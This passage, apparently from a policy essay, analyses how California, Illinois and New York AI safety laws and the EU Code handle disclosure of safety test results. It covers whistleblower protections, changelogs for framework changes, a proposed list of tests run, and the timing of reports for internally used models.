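The laws' weakness is that they require only summaries, so a developer can leave out a bad result without explaining why. It has to give a reason only if it writes about the result and then redacts the passage.

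Employees may know what a summary omits. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. In California, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. If a company's framework specifically promises a test, employees can also safely report that the company skipped it, because breaking the framework violates the law.

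The protection covers reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. It would therefore be little help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI researchers' contacts with METR. New York's law has no equivalent. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included both whistleblower protection and outside audits.

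California lawmakers similarly narrowed their bill. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version with annual audits starting in 2030, which are not in the final law. Lawmakers also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

### A duty to list

Laws could also require developers to say exactly what they changed or left out. Zhu found that developers' accounts left most framework changes at least partly unclear. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

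The existing rules require less. California requires a justification when a company materially changes its framework, and the EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either rule by writing that it made its safeguards less prescriptive, without naming the ones it loosened. Zhu found no sign that California's requirement had helped. Developers failed to clearly identify 60 percent of changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in five afterwards, but that is too few revisions to show what effect the law had.

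The same idea could apply to tests. A developer would list every safety test it ran on a model and mark each result as published, summarized or withheld. It wouldn't have to reveal the withheld results, but readers would know they existed.

Suppose a quarter of developers have no result, and publishing costs the rest 0.1. Without a list of withheld results, developers scoring below 0.44 stay silent, because they save the cost of publishing and can pass for developers that never tested. A complete list reveals that they tested, so only those scoring below 0.20 withhold their scores. The list more than halves the share of results that stay hidden, without requiring anyone to publish a score.

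A developer that describes two tests and omits a third may currently have said nothing false. If it had to declare that its list was complete, the omission would make that declaration false, and all three state laws already forbid false statements that are material. An auditor could check the list against the company's computing records.

But a list alone again gives developers a reason to choose ignorance. A developer that truthfully writes "not run" gets a rating of 0.50, because readers can see that it isn't hiding a result. If it runs the test, it can expect only 0.42 after the cost of publishing, and it must also pay for the test. The rules therefore need to require a core set of tests from every developer as well as the list. Developers could still leave out other tests, but readers would see which ones.

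### Should disclosure wait for release?

The state laws require a public safety report when a developer releases a model, which they define as making it available to third parties. Developers often use a new model inside the company first. If a developer starts using a model in January and releases it in June, the public gets its first report in June, after the model has spent five months writing code and handling sensitive systems. If the developer never releases the model, the public gets no report.

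All three laws require developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the regulator to agree to the change. The duty covers "any assessment" of these risks, so a developer that assessed nothing would have nothing to send, unless it had committed to an assessment in its framework.

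Some people would prefer regular public reports, perhaps quarterly, that also cover unreleased models once they are considerably more capable than those on sale. Companies are usually in a hurry before a launch, and safety staff may do poor work if a report is the only thing delaying it. Making reports due at release also gives companies a reason to keep a powerful model in-house, where fewer outsiders can examine it.

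The main argument for reporting at release is that customers and regulators can read the results before the model reaches millions of people. With quarterly reports, they might have to wait nearly three months. Developers could combine the two by publishing a short list of completed tests at release and the full results in the next quarterly report. Readers would know from the first day which results to expect, and staff would have time to write them up properly. If AI progress speeds up much further, even a three-month wait may be too long.

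### Burden, paperwork and security

Developers may object that these duties take skilled people away from safety work. The revenue threshold exempts small companies from most of the duties, and a developer can put the required information in a system card it already planned to publish. Listing tests should take little work for a company that keeps good records. Audits cost more, and there may not be enough auditors. California's abandoned audit rule would not have required audits until 2030, to give the profession time to grow.

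A more serious objection is that the rules will produce unusable documents. Zhu warns that a developer could mark every edit to its framework, even changes to punctuation, and leave readers to find the few that matter. A developer could similarly hide one withheld result in a list of hundreds of trivial ones. Requiring a fixed order, with the core tests first, would make such a result harder to hide. Illinois already requires machine-readable summaries, so outsiders could compare companies automatically if the format were standard.

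Security is the strongest reason for withholding results, but it rarely justifies withholding them from everyone. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving different information to different readers. Developers would give details of how they train their models only to governments. They would share information about risks and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute information of their own.

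They acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a technique for making a model safer may also make it more capable. Governments would also need to protect the material, because a leak from a regulator holding every company's worst results could do more damage than a leak from any one company. A regulator that couldn't keep the results safe could still ask for the list of tests and send inspectors to read the results at the developer's office.
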